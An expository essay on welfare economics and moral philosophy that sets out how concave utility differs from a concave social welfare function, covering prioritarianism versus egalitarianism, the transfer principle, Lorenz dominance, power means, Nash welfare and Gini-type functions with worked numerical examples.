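Economists apply concavity both to individual utility and to the social welfare function W, and the two uses are easy to confuse. Utility is concave in money because an extra dollar usually does less for a rich person than for a poor one. The concavity of W concerns whether an extra unit of *utility* matters less when it goes to someone better off.

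The diminishing marginal utility of money is by itself a strong argument for redistribution. The HET Website traces it to Jeremy Bentham and the utilitarians, who wanted to maximise the sum of utilities. If a dollar is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one, moving it from the rich person to the poor one raises the sum, even if the social welfare function W is not strictly concave.

To see how the two compound, suppose each person's utility is the square root of their income in thousands of dollars, and W is the sum of the square roots of these utilities. Incomes of 100 and 1 then give the utilities in outcome A, 10 and 1. The table gives the value per unit of a small gain to each person.

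| | Person 1 (income 100) | Person 2 (income 1) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility from extra money | 0.05 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Social value of extra utility | 0.158 | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| Social value of extra money | 0.0079 | 0.25 | 32 |

Each number in the last row is the product of the two above it. A utilitarian gives a small gain in money ten times as much weight when it goes to the poor person rather than the rich one, and the concave W raises this to about 32 times.

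When people get different amounts of utility from the same income, the two kinds of concavity can have opposite effects. Suppose we have an income of 100 to divide between two people, and an illness halves the utility person 2 gets from any income. An income of m then gives utility 2√m to person 1 and √m to person 2.

| W adds up | Income of person 1 | Income of person 2 | Utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
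| u | 80 | 20 | (17.9, 4.5) |
| √u | 61 | 39 | (15.7, 6.2) |
| ln u | 50 | 50 | (14.1, 7.1) |
| −1/u | 39 | 61 | (12.4, 7.8) |

The plain sum gives the ill person a fifth of the money, because money does more good elsewhere. Illness brings a person extra income only when W is more concave than the sum of logarithms. The economist Abba Lerner argued for equal incomes without using a concave W. As the HET Website reports his argument, we don't know who gets more from money, so we should treat each possibility as equally likely, and an equal split then does best on average. This works when we don't know who benefits more, but here we know who is ill.

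Kaplow (2003), in *Concavity of Utility, Concavity of Welfare, and Redistribution of Income*, shows that the concavity of utility and the concavity of W affect the value of redistribution differently, although writers on income taxation and inequality often treat them as interchangeable sources of concern about unequal incomes. The concavity of utility has a simple, direct effect, while the concavity of W has a subtler one that in some cases may not be very significant.

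The index from above, applied to the social value of money, shows one source of the difference. This combined index equals the index for utility as a function of money, plus the index for W multiplied by the percentage by which utility rises when income rises by 1%. In the first example it is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4, and 100 to the power 3/4 is the 32 in the table. Now suppose utility is 10 − 1/m. Incomes of 1 and 100 give utilities of 9 and 9.99, and a small gain in money produces 10,000 times as much utility for the poor person. Even if W is the sum of the logarithms of utility, it raises this ratio only to about 11,100, because the steeply concave utility function makes the two people almost equally well off.

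### The double-counting objection

If utility already falls off with income, why discount the gains of the well-off again? Many utilitarians think this second discount is a mistake. John Harsanyi, an economist who spent much of his career defending the plain sum, is the best-known example. The argument can be set out like this:

1. A person's utility measures how good that person's life is for them, so it already reflects the fact that extra money does less for the rich.
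2. Equal rises in utility are therefore equal benefits.
3. An equal benefit improves the outcome by the same amount whoever receives it.
4. So a unit of utility has the same social value for everyone, and W must be the sum.

For premise 1, Harsanyi relied on von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, which are numbers derived from a person's choices among lotteries. If someone pays 5 dollars for a one-in-a-thousand chance of 1,000 dollars, Harsanyi's explanation is that winning matters at least a thousand times as much to that person as losing the 5, perhaps because the prize would cover the deposit on a car they badly need. On this account, the choice measures how important the outcomes are to the person and doesn't just reveal a taste for gambling.

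Amartya Sen rejected this. *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin 2016) quotes his complaint that Harsanyi has no independent concept of utility of which social welfare is the sum. *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* (Greaves 2017) summarises this reply, which the economist John Weymark shares: even if overall good is a sum of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, Harsanyi has not connected those utilities with well-being. If a cautious person's choices among lotteries follow the square root of well-being, then adding up the utilities from those choices means adding up square roots of well-being, and Harsanyi's own W is strictly concave in well-being. Whether the utilities measure well-being is a question about risk. But Sen's reply doesn't refute the objection for someone who has a better measure of well-being, since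 premises 2 and 3 remain.

Parfit accepts that utility measures how good a life is and denies premise 3. On the Priority View, equal benefits can differ in moral weight because utility itself has "diminishing marginal moral importance". The discount on money is then a fact about what money does for a person, and the discount on utility is a judgement about how much the result matters, so nothing is counted twice. Parfit compares a person's level of utility to altitude. People high on a mountain find it harder to breathe, and would do so even if nobody lived lower down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) states the view formally as ranking outcomes by the sum of g(w), where w is a person's well-being and g is strictly increasing and strictly concave.

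Parfit's opening example, borrowed from Thomas Nagel, has a parent choose between the city, where a sick child can get treatment, and a suburb, where a healthy child would be happier. Parfit gives the healthy and the sick child welfare levels of (20, 10) in the city and (25, 9) in the suburb. The sum favours the suburb by 34 to 30. A mild discount on further gains doesn't change this, because the sum of square roots also favours the suburb (8 against 7.63), and so does the product (225 against 200). With the sum of −1/u the city wins, but barely (−0.150 against −0.151). So anyone who would move to the city, and takes the numbers literally, needs W to be almost as concave as the sum of −1/u, which is quite a strong form of priority.

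As Otsuka, in *Prioritarianism and the Measure of Utility*, spells out, Parfit's view can give us stronger reason to help a worse-off person even when the benefit is smaller. Otsuka challenges the view on the ground that its plausibility depends on what counts as an equal increase in utility, and argues that it cannot accommodate the measure that von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms supply. Broome goes further and doubts that there is a separate view here at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the argument in roughly this form:

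1. Suppose we rank outcomes by the sum of g(w).
2. Define a new measure of well-being, w* = g(w).
3. The ranking is now the plain sum of w*.
4. So the supposed alternative to utilitarianism is a form of utilitarianism.

Steps 1 to 3 are just algebra. Step 4 follows only if w* is as legitimate a measure of how well off people are as w. Broome suggests that our notion of an *amount* of good may get its meaning from how we weigh one benefit against another. If so, saying that a gain weighs more means that it is larger, and premises 2 and 3 of the double-counting argument must be true or false together.

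The legal scholar Matthew Adler answers that w and w* make different claims about people's lives. On w, the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 9 to 10. On w*, with g the square root, it is about two and a half times as large. We should decide which measure is right by looking at the lives, not by adjusting the measure to fit the moral ranking. Adler also offers a reason for denying premise 3. When two people's interests conflict, each has a claim to the outcome that is better for them. If a person's level affects the strength of their claim at all, the worse-off person has the stronger claim to an equal benefit. A utilitarian will say that the level has no effect, so his argument clarifies the disagreement more than it resolves it.

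Adler's reply is convincing where we have an independent measure of benefit. Suppose one patient will die at 30 and another at 70, every year of life is equally good, and a drug can give either of them five more years. Many people would give it to the younger patient, and they can do so without thinking that the younger patient gains more. Echenique and colleagues point out that medical ethics often does measure utility in life-years or survival probabilities. It is harder to say whether moving from hunger to sufficiency is as large a gain as moving from comfort to luxury. In that case, "a larger benefit" and "an equal benefit that matters more" may be two descriptions of one judgement, and Broome's suspicion seems reasonable, though the ranking of outcomes is the same under either description.

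Real double counting can also arise from the way analysts estimate utility. Suppose an analyst asks people how they would divide money between rich and poor strangers, and finds that they act as if the value of an income m were its fourth root. The fourth root could combine a square root for utility with a square root for social value, as in the table above, or it could be the utility function itself, with social welfare a plain sum. An analyst who treats the fourth root as utility and then adds a concave W will discount the gains of the rich too much, because the answers already included people's moral judgement. Asking people about gambles with their own income would help to distinguish the two explanations. Someone whose utility is the square root of income is indifferent between 25,000 dollars for sure and an even chance of 100,000 or nothing, while someone whose utility is the fourth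 root would accept 6,250 for sure instead of the gamble. This method assumes, as Harsanyi did, that such choices reflect how good the incomes are for the person.

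## When concavity favours equality

Concavity discounts a person's further gains relative to their own earlier ones. It doesn't by itself compare one person with another, so a concave W can ignore inequality or even favour it.

Suppose two people share ten units of utility. The plain sum is concave but ranks every division equally. The function W = 0.9√u1 + 0.1√u2 is strictly concave, but its value is higher at (8, 2) than at (5, 5), 2.69 against 2.24. Its maximum is at about (9.88, 0.12). Person 1's gains count for less as person 1 becomes better off, but they count nine times as much as person 2's when the two have equal utility. Their gains count equally only when person 1 has 81 times as much utility as person 2.

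The plain sum fails to favour equality because it isn't strictly concave. The weighted function fails because it treats the two people differently.

### Anonymity

The weighted function violates anonymity, since swapping the two utilities changes W from 2.69 at (8, 2) to 1.56 at (2, 8). The sum of square roots, the plain sum, the product and the minimum all satisfy anonymity.

Concavity favours equality between people when W is also anonymous. For example, the profile (5, 5) lies halfway between (8, 2) and (2, 8), which an anonymous W ranks equally. If W is concave, (5, 5) must be at least as good as either, and if W is strictly concave, it must be better.

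This holds for a given total of utility. When equality would reduce the total, a strictly concave, anonymous W may still choose an unequal outcome. In the earlier illness example, incomes of 80 for person 2 and 20 for person 1 would have given both a utility of 8.9. Even the sum of −1/u ranked (12.4, 7.8) higher, because its total utility is about 20 instead of about 18.

### The transfer principle

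The transfer principle extends this reasoning from perfect equality to any narrowing of a gap. Under this principle, moving utility from a better-off person to a worse-off one does not lower W, provided the giver does not end up worse off than the recipient. According to Dubey and Laguzzi (2020), in *Equitable preference relations on infinite utility streams*, the British economist Arthur Pigou hinted at the idea in 1912, and Hugh Dalton stated it in *The Measurement of the Inequality of Incomes* (1920). Both were writing about income. People cannot hand over utility as they do money, so for utilities the principle is just a way of comparing two lists of utilities. Transferring bundles of goods between people with different tastes raises separate problems.

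Endriss (2008), in *Social Welfare Orderings*, uses a slightly broader version that requires only that the total stay the same and the gap between the two people shrink. It allows a move from (8, 2) to (3, 7), which makes the giver the poorer of the two. If W is anonymous, the two versions are equivalent, because (3, 7) is as good as (7, 3).

Any anonymous, quasi-concave W satisfies the transfer principle. The proof is short:

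1. In profile u, person i has utility a and person j has a lower utility b. We move an amount d from i to j, where d is at most half the gap.
2. Let u′ be the mirror image of u, in which i has b, j has a, and everyone else is as before. By anonymity, W(u′) = W(u).
3. Mix the two profiles in the proportions 1 − t and t, where t = d/(a − b). Person i now has a − t(a − b) = a − d, and person j has b + d. Nobody else's utility differs between u and u′, so nobody else's changes. The mixture is therefore exactly the profile after the transfer.
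4. By quasi-concavity, W at the mixture is at least the smaller of W(u) and W(u′). These are equal, so the transfer does not lower W.

For example, moving one unit from (8, 2) gives (7, 3), which is five sixths of (8, 2) plus one sixth of (2, 8).

Benabbou, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020) use this mirror-image argument for strictly concave functions in *Finding Fair and Efficient Allocations for Matroid Rank Valuations*, which studies how to share out indivisible things such as places on university courses. The transfer always raises W if W is strictly concave, but may leave it unchanged if W is only concave. For example, the minimum is 1 at both (9, 5, 1) and (8, 6, 1).

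The principle assumes that nothing is lost in the transfer, which critics consider unrealistic. Dubey and Laguzzi report that Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel studied versions with a loss, and found that W must be more sharply concave than the logarithm to satisfy them. For example, if someone at 8 gives up 10% and someone at 2 gains 10%, the rich person loses 0.8 and the poor person gains only 0.2. The sum of logarithms falls slightly, from 2.77 to 2.76, while the sum of −1/u, which is more sharply concave, rises from −0.63 to −0.59.

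### Schur-concavity

A welfare function is **Schur-concave** if it is anonymous and satisfies the transfer principle. Mathematicians usually define the property through an ordering of lists called majorization, but Gajdos (2004) notes that the two definitions agree. *Diversity in Choice as Majorization* (2024) proves a version of this equivalence for lists of whole numbers, in which each transfer moves a single unit.

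If W is smooth and anonymous, it is Schur-concave exactly when, for any two people, a small gain to the better-off one never adds more to W than the same gain to the worse-off one. The product of two people's utilities meets this condition because a small gain to either person is multiplied by the other's utility. The product is therefore Schur-concave, although it isn't concave.

The product is at least quasi-concave, and *Water-Filling is Universally Minimax Optimal* (2026) cites the result that every anonymous, quasi-concave function is Schur-concave. The converse is false. For example, suppose someone thinks a gap between two people is bad, but stops minding further increases once it is wide enough. Let W be the sum of the utilities minus a penalty of half the gap, up to a maximum penalty of 2.

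| Profile | Sum | Gap | Penalty | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| (10, 2) | 12 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| (7.5, 3.5), halfway between them | 11 | 4 | 2 | 9 |

This W is anonymous, and it satisfies the transfer principle because narrowing the gap never increases the penalty. It also satisfies strong Pareto, since giving the better-off person an extra unit adds at most half a unit to the penalty. But W is lower at the halfway profile than at either end, so it isn't quasi-concave, and no function that ranks profiles the same way is concave. Someone can therefore accept the transfer principle and still reject concavity.

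The difference disappears if W is a sum of f(u) over people, with the same continuous f for everyone. Dubey and Laguzzi credit the economist Anthony Atkinson with showing in 1970 that such a W satisfies the transfer principle exactly when f is concave. If f is concave, the principle follows from the proof above. If f is not concave, it rises more over some step than over a lower step of the same size. Moving that amount of utility from a person at the top of the higher step to a person at the bottom of the lower step then reduces W.

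### When all concave sums agree

Different concave functions often disagree, as the square root and −1/u did about Nagel's choice between city and suburb. A theorem by the mathematicians G. H. Hardy, J. E. Littlewood and George Pólya identifies the cases in which they cannot. Here are three ways to divide 18 units among three people:

| Profile | Poorest person | Poorest two together | Sum of √u | Sum of ln u | Sum of −1/u |
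|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P = (2, 7, 9) | 2 | 9 | 7.06 | 4.84 | −0.75 |
| Q = (3, 4, 11) | 3 | 7 | 7.05 | 4.88 | −0.67 |
| R = (4, 6, 8) | 4 | 10 | 7.28 | 5.26 | −0.54 |

A Lorenz curve plots the share of the total that goes to each poorest fraction of the population. In P, the poorest third has 11% of the total and the poorest two thirds have 50%. In R, the shares are 22% and 56%. R **Lorenz-dominates** P, which means that its curve is nowhere lower and is higher somewhere. For two profiles with the same total, the theorem makes the following three statements equivalent:

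1. A series of transfers, together with swaps if necessary, leads from the first profile to the second.
2. For every k, the k poorest people in the second profile together have at least as much as the k poorest in the first.
3. The sum of f(u) is at least as high in the second profile as in the first, for every concave f.

*Does the Gini index represent people's views on inequality?* (2024) gives the theorem in terms of transfers. Le Breton and Trannoy (1987), in *Measures of Inequality As an Aggregation of Individual Preferences about Income Distribution*, use averaging, in which each person's new utility is a weighted average of the old ones and the weights placed on each old utility across everyone's new utilities also add up to one. Transfers and this kind of averaging can reach the same profiles.

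P and R illustrate the theorem. Moving one unit from person 2 to person 1 turns P into (3, 6, 9), and moving another from person 3 to person 1 gives R. The poorest person has 4 in R and 2 in P, and the poorest two together have 10 in R and 9 in P. R also has the higher value for all three concave sums in the table. But the Lorenz curves of P and Q cross, because the poorest person has more in Q and the poorest two together have more in P. No series of transfers from richer to poorer turns either into the other. The sum of square roots is higher for P, and the sum of logarithms is higher for Q.

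To see why running totals determine what every concave function does, consider functions that count each person's utility only up to some cap. With a cap of 3, the totals are 8 for P, 9 for Q and 9 for R. With a cap of 7, they are 16, 14 and 17. R's total is at least as high as the others at every cap. Apart from a straight-line part, which cannot matter when the totals are equal, a concave function is a blend of capped functions or a limit of such blends. So R is at least as good as P and Q under every concave function. Q is ahead of P at a cap of 3 but behind at a cap of 7, so which of them is better depends on the blend.

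If the totals differ, we can compare the running totals in the same way, but the resulting ranking is guaranteed only for functions f that are increasing as well as concave. In the example from the start, the running totals are 1 and 11 for A, 4 and 9 for B, and 4 and 8 for C. Every increasing concave sum therefore ranks B at least as high as C. Such a sum may rank A above or below B, which is why the plain sum and the sum of square roots rank them differently.

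Atkinson brought this result into the study of income inequality in 1970. Foster, Majumdar and Mitra (1990) call his finding surprising because economists had used the Lorenz curve mainly to describe inequality, not to judge welfare. Serge-Christophe Kolm had published similar ideas in 1969. Aaberge and colleagues (2017) recount that Atkinson learned of them only after a journal had accepted his own article.

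The same mathematics applies to risk. Joseph Stiglitz recalls in *Simple Formulae for Optimal Income Taxation and the Measurement of Inequality* that he and Michael Rothschild had asked when every risk-averse person would consider one distribution riskier than another, and that Atkinson saw how their answer could be read in terms of Lorenz curves. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1973) then wrote about inequality directly in *Some further results on the measurement of inequality*. In the same year, Dasgupta, Sen and Starrett (1973) showed in *Notes on the measurement of inequality* that any increasing, anonymous and quasi-concave W satisfies the transfer principle, even if W is not a sum. If R Lorenz-dominates P, transfers can turn P into R, so every Schur-concave W ranks R at least as high, whether or not W is additive.

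With two people and a fixed total, the profile with the smaller gap is always better if transfers strictly improve W, so every comparison is settled. With three or more people, many Lorenz curves cross, and those comparisons remain open. Le Breton and Trannoy ask whether society could settle them by combining its members' rankings. They suppose that everyone accepts anonymity and the strict transfer principle but may rank distributions differently when their Lorenz curves cross. They prove that, even then, no rule for combining people's rankings of the ways to divide a fixed total among three or more people can satisfy Arrow's conditions, which require the rule to follow unanimous preferences, compare two distributions using only how people rank those two, and not make one person a dictator.

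### Priority and equality

The sum of square roots favours equality at a given total utility, but it takes the square root of each person's utility separately, with no term for the gap between people. This matches Parfit's Priority View, whereas egalitarians think inequality is bad in itself.

The transfer principle does not distinguish egalitarianism from prioritarianism. In *The Equivalence of Egalitarianism and Prioritarianism*, Enflo (2022) formulates a minimal condition for each view and proves that the two conditions are equivalent. The egalitarian condition is that, if two profiles have the same total and differ only in the utilities of one pair of people, the profile with the smaller gap between them is better. The prioritarian condition is that adding a given amount of utility to the worse-off of two people is better than adding it to the better-off one. Suppose we have one unit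 to add to (7, 2). Giving it to person 2 produces (7, 3), and giving it to person 1 produces (8, 2). Both conditions favour (7, 3). We can describe any transfer in the same way, as a choice between two people who could receive the same added amount.

In *Equality and Priority*, Parfit (1997) describes a world where half the people are at 100 and half at 200, and neither half knows that the other exists. An egalitarian can say it would be better if everyone were at 145, because inequality is bad in itself, even if it has no effects. Someone who holds the Priority View can agree, because the worse-off half's gain of 45 matters more than the better-off half's loss of 55. But the Priority View doesn't guarantee this answer. Counting each half as one person, the sum of square roots is slightly higher in the unequal world (24.14 against 24.08), while the sum of logarithms is higher in the equal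 one.

To distinguish the views, we need to change the utility of someone the choice doesn't affect. W is **separable** across people if its ranking of two profiles never depends on the utility of anyone whose utility is the same in both. Every sum of f(u) is separable, because an unaffected person adds the same amount to both totals. A function that subtracts a penalty for gaps in utility usually isn't separable.

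The choice between A = (10, 1) and B = (5, 4) can be extended by adding a third person whose utility is the same in both. One egalitarian function for this case is the sum of the three utilities minus a quarter of the sum of the utility gaps between each pair of people.

| Third person | Profile | Sum | Total gap | Sum minus a quarter of the gap | Sum of √u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At 0 | A: (10, 1, 0) | 11 | 20 | 6 | 4.16 |
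| At 0 | B: (5, 4, 0) | 9 | 10 | 6.5 | 4.24 |
| At 12 | A: (10, 1, 12) | 23 | 22 | 17.5 | 7.63 |
| At 12 | B: (5, 4, 12) | 21 | 16 | 17 | 7.70 |

The sum of square roots ranks B above A in both cases. The egalitarian function ranks B above A if the third person is at 0, and A above B if the third person is at 12. Raising person 1 from 5 to 10 moves them further from someone at 0 but closer to someone at 12, so the extra inequality in A is smaller when the third person is well off.

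Concavity doesn't favour one function over the other. The egalitarian function equals 1.5 times the lowest utility, plus the middle utility, plus half the highest. It is anonymous and concave, and satisfies strong Pareto and the transfer principle. These properties don't settle whether to accept separability.

Parfit gives a reason to accept separability when he asks why it would matter if, unknown to him, people in some distant country were better off than he is. Without separability, a hospital choosing between two patients might first have to find out how everyone else in the world is faring. The main reason to reject separability is that fairness often involves comparing people. If almost everybody is at 12, someone left at 5 may have a complaint that they would not have if almost everybody were at 0. The sum of square roots cannot reflect that complaint unless unfair treatment already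 lowers the person's utility.

### Does the distinction matter?

Broome (2015), in *Equality versus Priority*, argues that prioritarianism and egalitarianism must sometimes rank alternatives differently. He treats prioritarianism as separable and egalitarianism as non-separable, and describes two alternatives, G and H, that a prioritarian must find equally good, while an egalitarian must prefer G. For example, a coin toss could decide the outcomes. In G, both people end up at 9 if the coin lands heads and both at 4 if it lands tails. In H, one person ends up at 9 and the other at 4, and the coin decides which. A prioritarian who ranks alternatives by the expected sum of square roots finds them equally good, since the sum is 6 or 4 in G, averaging 5, and always 5 in H. An egalitarian prefers G because each person faces the same odds in both, but only H leads to inequality.

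Fleurbaey (2015), in *Equality versus Priority*, questions the distinction between egalitarianism and prioritarianism. He separates the reasons for a ranking from the ranking itself, and argues that one can favour both equality and separability. An egalitarian could, for example, adopt the sum of square roots. It ranks (8, 2) level with (4.5, 4.5), so 4.5 is the equally distributed equivalent. The average of 8 and 2 is 5, and an egalitarian can describe the missing 0.5 as the loss due to inequality. A prioritarian would explain the same ranking by saying that benefits matter more at 2 than at 8.

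Enflo goes further and argues that any measure suitable for one view is suitable for the other. She allows one possible exception. Egalitarians might have a reason to avoid separable functions if the formula itself has to show that welfare depends on inequality, but she doubts that it has to. She also classifies functions that weight people by rank, like the egalitarian one in the table, as a kind of prioritarianism, on which being worse off means being worse off *than others*. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Equality versus Priority*, excludes these functions by defining prioritarianism so that the moral value of a person's welfare depends only on that person's own level.

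Enflo and Fleurbaey are right that neither view has a formula of its own, but anyone choosing between A and B when the third person is at 12 still needs to know whether W is separable, whatever they call themselves. Broome's argument is strongest as an argument about that choice, because his conclusion depends on treating separability as part of what distinguishes the two views, which Fleurbaey's egalitarians don't accept. Temkin also thinks the distinction matters, and argues in *Equality, priority or what?* that priority is no substitute for equality.

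In *Equality versus Priority* (2015), Daniel Hausman rejects the choice between labels and argues that we should ask why inequalities matter. He answers that reducing them serves a commitment to people's equal moral status. This is a plausible reason to care about distribution, but it leaves open how much the third person's utility should affect the choice between A and B.

The World Health Organization commissioned the main papers in the 2015 symposium. Separability matters in health policy because an agency with a separable W can compare two treatment programmes using only data on the people whose health they would affect. Without separability, it may also need to know how well off everyone else is.

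## Welfare functions that satisfy both axioms

Neither axiom implies the other. The sum of squares, u1² + u2², satisfies strong Pareto when utilities are nonnegative, because raising anyone's utility raises its square. But its value is 100 at both (10, 0) and (0, 10), and only 50 at (5, 5), halfway between them, so it isn't concave or even quasi-concave. It represents the view that a gain matters more the better off the recipient already is.

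The mean minus the variance is concave, because the mean is linear and the variance is convex, but it violates even weak Pareto. If person 1's utility stays at 1 while person 2's rises, the function goes from 1 at (1, 1) up to 1.25 at (1, 2), then falls to 1 at (1, 3) and −11 at (1, 9), where the mean is 5 and the variance 16. A small gain to someone raises this function only if that person is less than half a unit above the mean, and the size of a unit is arbitrary. If we divide all the utilities by ten, the change from (1, 1) to (1, 9) becomes a change from (0.1, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9), which raises the function from 0.1 to 0.34.

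Functions that can fall when someone gains, such as the mean minus the variance, are also awkward to use when we don't know people's utilities exactly. Suppose person 1's utility is between 4 and 6, and person 2's is between 3 and 5. If W never falls when someone gains, the true welfare lies between W(4, 3) and W(6, 5). For the geometric mean, these bounds are 3.46 and 5.48. The mean minus the variance is 3.25 at (4, 3) and 5.25 at (6, 5), but the true profile could be (6, 3), where it is only 2.25. *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* (Pardeshi, Foubert and Singh, 2026) uses the fact that W never falls when someone gains to bound welfare when a decision-maker repeatedly allocates a scarce resource, such as tutoring slots, and only gradually learns how much each person benefits.

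### Sums of concave functions

The sum of f(u) over people satisfies both axioms if f is strictly increasing and concave. If someone gains and nobody loses, at least one term rises and none falls, so the sum satisfies strong Pareto. The sum is also concave because each term is.

f has to be strictly increasing. The capped functions used above to compare Lorenz curves are concave, but with a cap of 7, a move from (8, 8) to (9, 9) adds nothing, which violates weak Pareto. *Easier, but Not Easy* (2026), which studies algorithms for dividing goods, uses the name "separable concave welfare" for a broader class in which each person can have a different f. Such sums need not be anonymous, so they can favour inequality, as 0.9√u1 + 0.1√u2 did.

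### Power means

The most widely used sums of this kind take f to be a power of utility. Averaging the powers and then undoing the power gives the power mean:

M_p(u) = ((u1^p + ... + un^p) / n)^(1/p)

The power mean with p = 1 is the average. As p approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean, and as p approaches minus infinity it approaches the minimum. The sums of √u and −1/u used in earlier examples rank profiles the same way as the power means with p = 1/2 and p = −1, respectively.

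If all utilities are positive, every power mean with a finite p satisfies strong Pareto. When p is negative, u^p falls as u rises, but raising the average to the power 1/p is also a decreasing function, so the mean rises.

A power mean is concave if p is at most 1. The proof uses the fact that doubling everyone's utility doubles M_p, and likewise for any other multiple:

1. Let u and v be two profiles with power means a and b. Dividing u by a and v by b gives two profiles whose power means are both 1.
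2. M_p ranks profiles in the same way as a sum of concave functions, so it is quasi-concave. Any mixture of the two rescaled profiles therefore has a power mean of at least 1.
3. The profile u + v is (a + b) times such a mixture, with proportions a/(a + b) and b/(a + b). Its power mean is therefore at least a + b.
4. Halving u + v gives the profile halfway between u and v, whose power mean is therefore at least the average of a and b.

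Applying steps 1 to 3 to tu and (1 − t)v covers every other mixture. Step 2 fails if p is above 1. For example, M_p with p = 2 ranks profiles by the sum of squares.

The index λ, which measures how quickly the weight on a person's gains falls, equals 1 − p for a power mean. Goel, Hulett and Plaut (2018), in *Markets Beyond Nash Welfare for Leontief Utilities*, call the exponent itself the inequality aversion parameter, although a lower exponent means more aversion to inequality. They also leave out the division by n. Leaving it out doesn't affect the ranking of profiles for a fixed population, but it makes the values grow without limit as p falls towards 0. At (1, 1), for example, the undivided version is 2 when p = 1 and 1,024 when p = 0.1.

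In the opening example, the ranking of A = (10, 1), B = (5, 4) and C = (4, 4) changes twice as p falls. When p is above about 0.56, the order from best to worst is A, B, C. Between about 0.56 and 0.36 it is B, A, C, and below that it is B, C, A. B ranks above C for every finite p because of strong Pareto. The two tie only in the limit as p → −∞, where the welfare function becomes the minimum.

Goel and colleagues use a computer network to illustrate what maximising the plain sum of utilities can do. The network has two links, each with capacity 1. User 1 needs only the first link, user 2 needs only the second, and user 3 needs equal capacity on both. Each user's utility is the capacity they can use. If user 3 gets x on each link, the utilities are (1 − x, 1 − x, x).

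| Welfare function | User 3's capacity | Utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Sum (p = 1) | 0 | (1, 1, 0) |
| p = 1/2 | 0.20 | (0.80, 0.80, 0.20) |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0.33 | (0.67, 0.67, 0.33) |
| p = −1 | 0.41 | (0.59, 0.59, 0.41) |
| Minimum | 0.50 | (0.50, 0.50, 0.50) |

Each unit user 3 gains takes capacity from two people, so maximizing total utility gives user 3 nothing. Lower values of p give more weight to user 3's gains but reduce total utility.

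A market can also produce some of these divisions. Suppose each user has a budget of 1 and money has no other use. If capacity costs 1.5 per unit on both links, users 1 and 2 each buy 0.67 and user 3 buys 0.33 on each link, which maximises the geometric mean. Eisenberg and Gale proved that, when prices are proportional to quantity, such a market maximises the geometric mean for a large class of utility functions. Goel and colleagues extend the result, for networks like this one, to other values of p below 1 by making the price of x units proportional to x^(1−p). With p = −1, twice the capacity costs four times as much, and with p = 1/2 it costs only about 1.4 times as much. No such prices can produce the division that maximises the sum, because that division gives user 3 nothing and user 3 could always afford to buy something.

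Power means are also convenient when a planner doesn't know what will arrive next. In *Online Generalized-Mean Welfare Maximization*, Yang, Kumar and Kroer (2026) study items that arrive one at a time, such as donations to a food bank, and must be given away immediately. They prove that if the arrivals follow a stable random pattern, giving each item to the recipient whose gain raises the power mean most is nearly optimal for any finite p below 1. The shortfall in average utility, compared with planning with full knowledge of the arrivals, is roughly inversely proportional to the number of items.

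### Nash welfare

The geometric mean is also known as Nash welfare, after the mathematician John Nash, whose solution to the problem of bargaining between two people maximises the product of their gains. The weighted version is

W = u1^w1 × ... × un^wn

where the weights are positive and add up to 1. It satisfies strong Pareto when all utilities are positive, and it is concave. The total of the weights matters, since with weights of 0.9 for each of two people, W is the function that failed concavity earlier. Unequal weights violate anonymity, and with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 the best way to divide ten units is (9, 1).

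Multiplying one person's utilities by a constant doesn't change how Nash welfare ranks profiles, so the weights can determine how to divide something even when people benefit from it at very different rates. Suppose a carer has ten hours to divide between two people who start with utility 0, and each hour adds 0.8 to person 1's utility or 0.2 to person 2's. With equal weights, Nash welfare is highest when each person gets five hours, and this would still be true if person 1 gained 8 per hour. In a similar result by Pardeshi and colleagues, each person's chance of receiving a resource depends on the weights and not on how much anyone would benefit.

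This is an advantage if we don't trust comparisons of benefit between people, because we can divide the hours without them. It is a drawback if we do trust them, since most people would want to know that an hour helps person 1 four times as much as person 2, though they might disagree about which of them should then get more hours.

Zero utilities cause a more serious problem, because strong Pareto fails whenever someone is at zero. For example, the profiles (0, 5) and (0, 9) both have a geometric mean of 0. Even in a population of a million, one person at zero makes the outcome as bad as one in which everyone is at zero. The same problem occurs for negative values of p, but not for values between 0 and 1. Anyone using Nash welfare therefore needs a meaningful zero and a reason to think that nobody will reach it.

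### Kolm and Gini functions

Serge-Christophe Kolm's family of functions avoids this problem, because it needs no meaningful zero and allows negative utilities. For a positive number k, which sets the degree of inequality aversion,

W = −(1/k) × ln((e^(−k·u1) + ... + e^(−k·un)) / n)

This ranks profiles by the sum of −e^(−ku). Since −e^(−ku) is increasing in u, strong Pareto holds. It is also concave, and Pardeshi and colleagues show that W itself is concave. Adding 10 to everyone's utility adds 10 to W, so the ranking stays the same. But changing the unit of utility can change the ranking. With k = 0.1, W is 4.52 for A, 4.49 for B and 4 for C. If we multiply all the utilities by ten and keep the same k, W becomes 16.9 for A, 43.8 for B and 40 for C, so A falls from first to last.

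Generalised Gini functions keep the same ranking after either kind of change, as long as it is the same for everyone. They arrange the utilities from lowest to highest and take a weighted sum, with larger weights on the lower ranks:

W = w1 × (lowest) + w2 × (second lowest) + ... + wn × (highest), where w1 ≥ w2 ≥ ... ≥ wn ≥ 0

The egalitarian function used above, with weights of 1.5, 1 and 0.5, is an example. Strong Pareto holds exactly when every weight is positive.

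Concavity is less obvious, because people can change rank. Pardeshi and colleagues prove it by considering every way of assigning the weights to people. For B = (5, 4) with weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the two assignments give weighted sums of 4.33 and 4.67. The smallest sum always comes from giving larger weights to worse-off people, so W is the minimum of these sums. Each sum is linear, and the minimum of linear functions is concave. If better-off people got the larger weights, W would be the maximum of the sums, and therefore convex.

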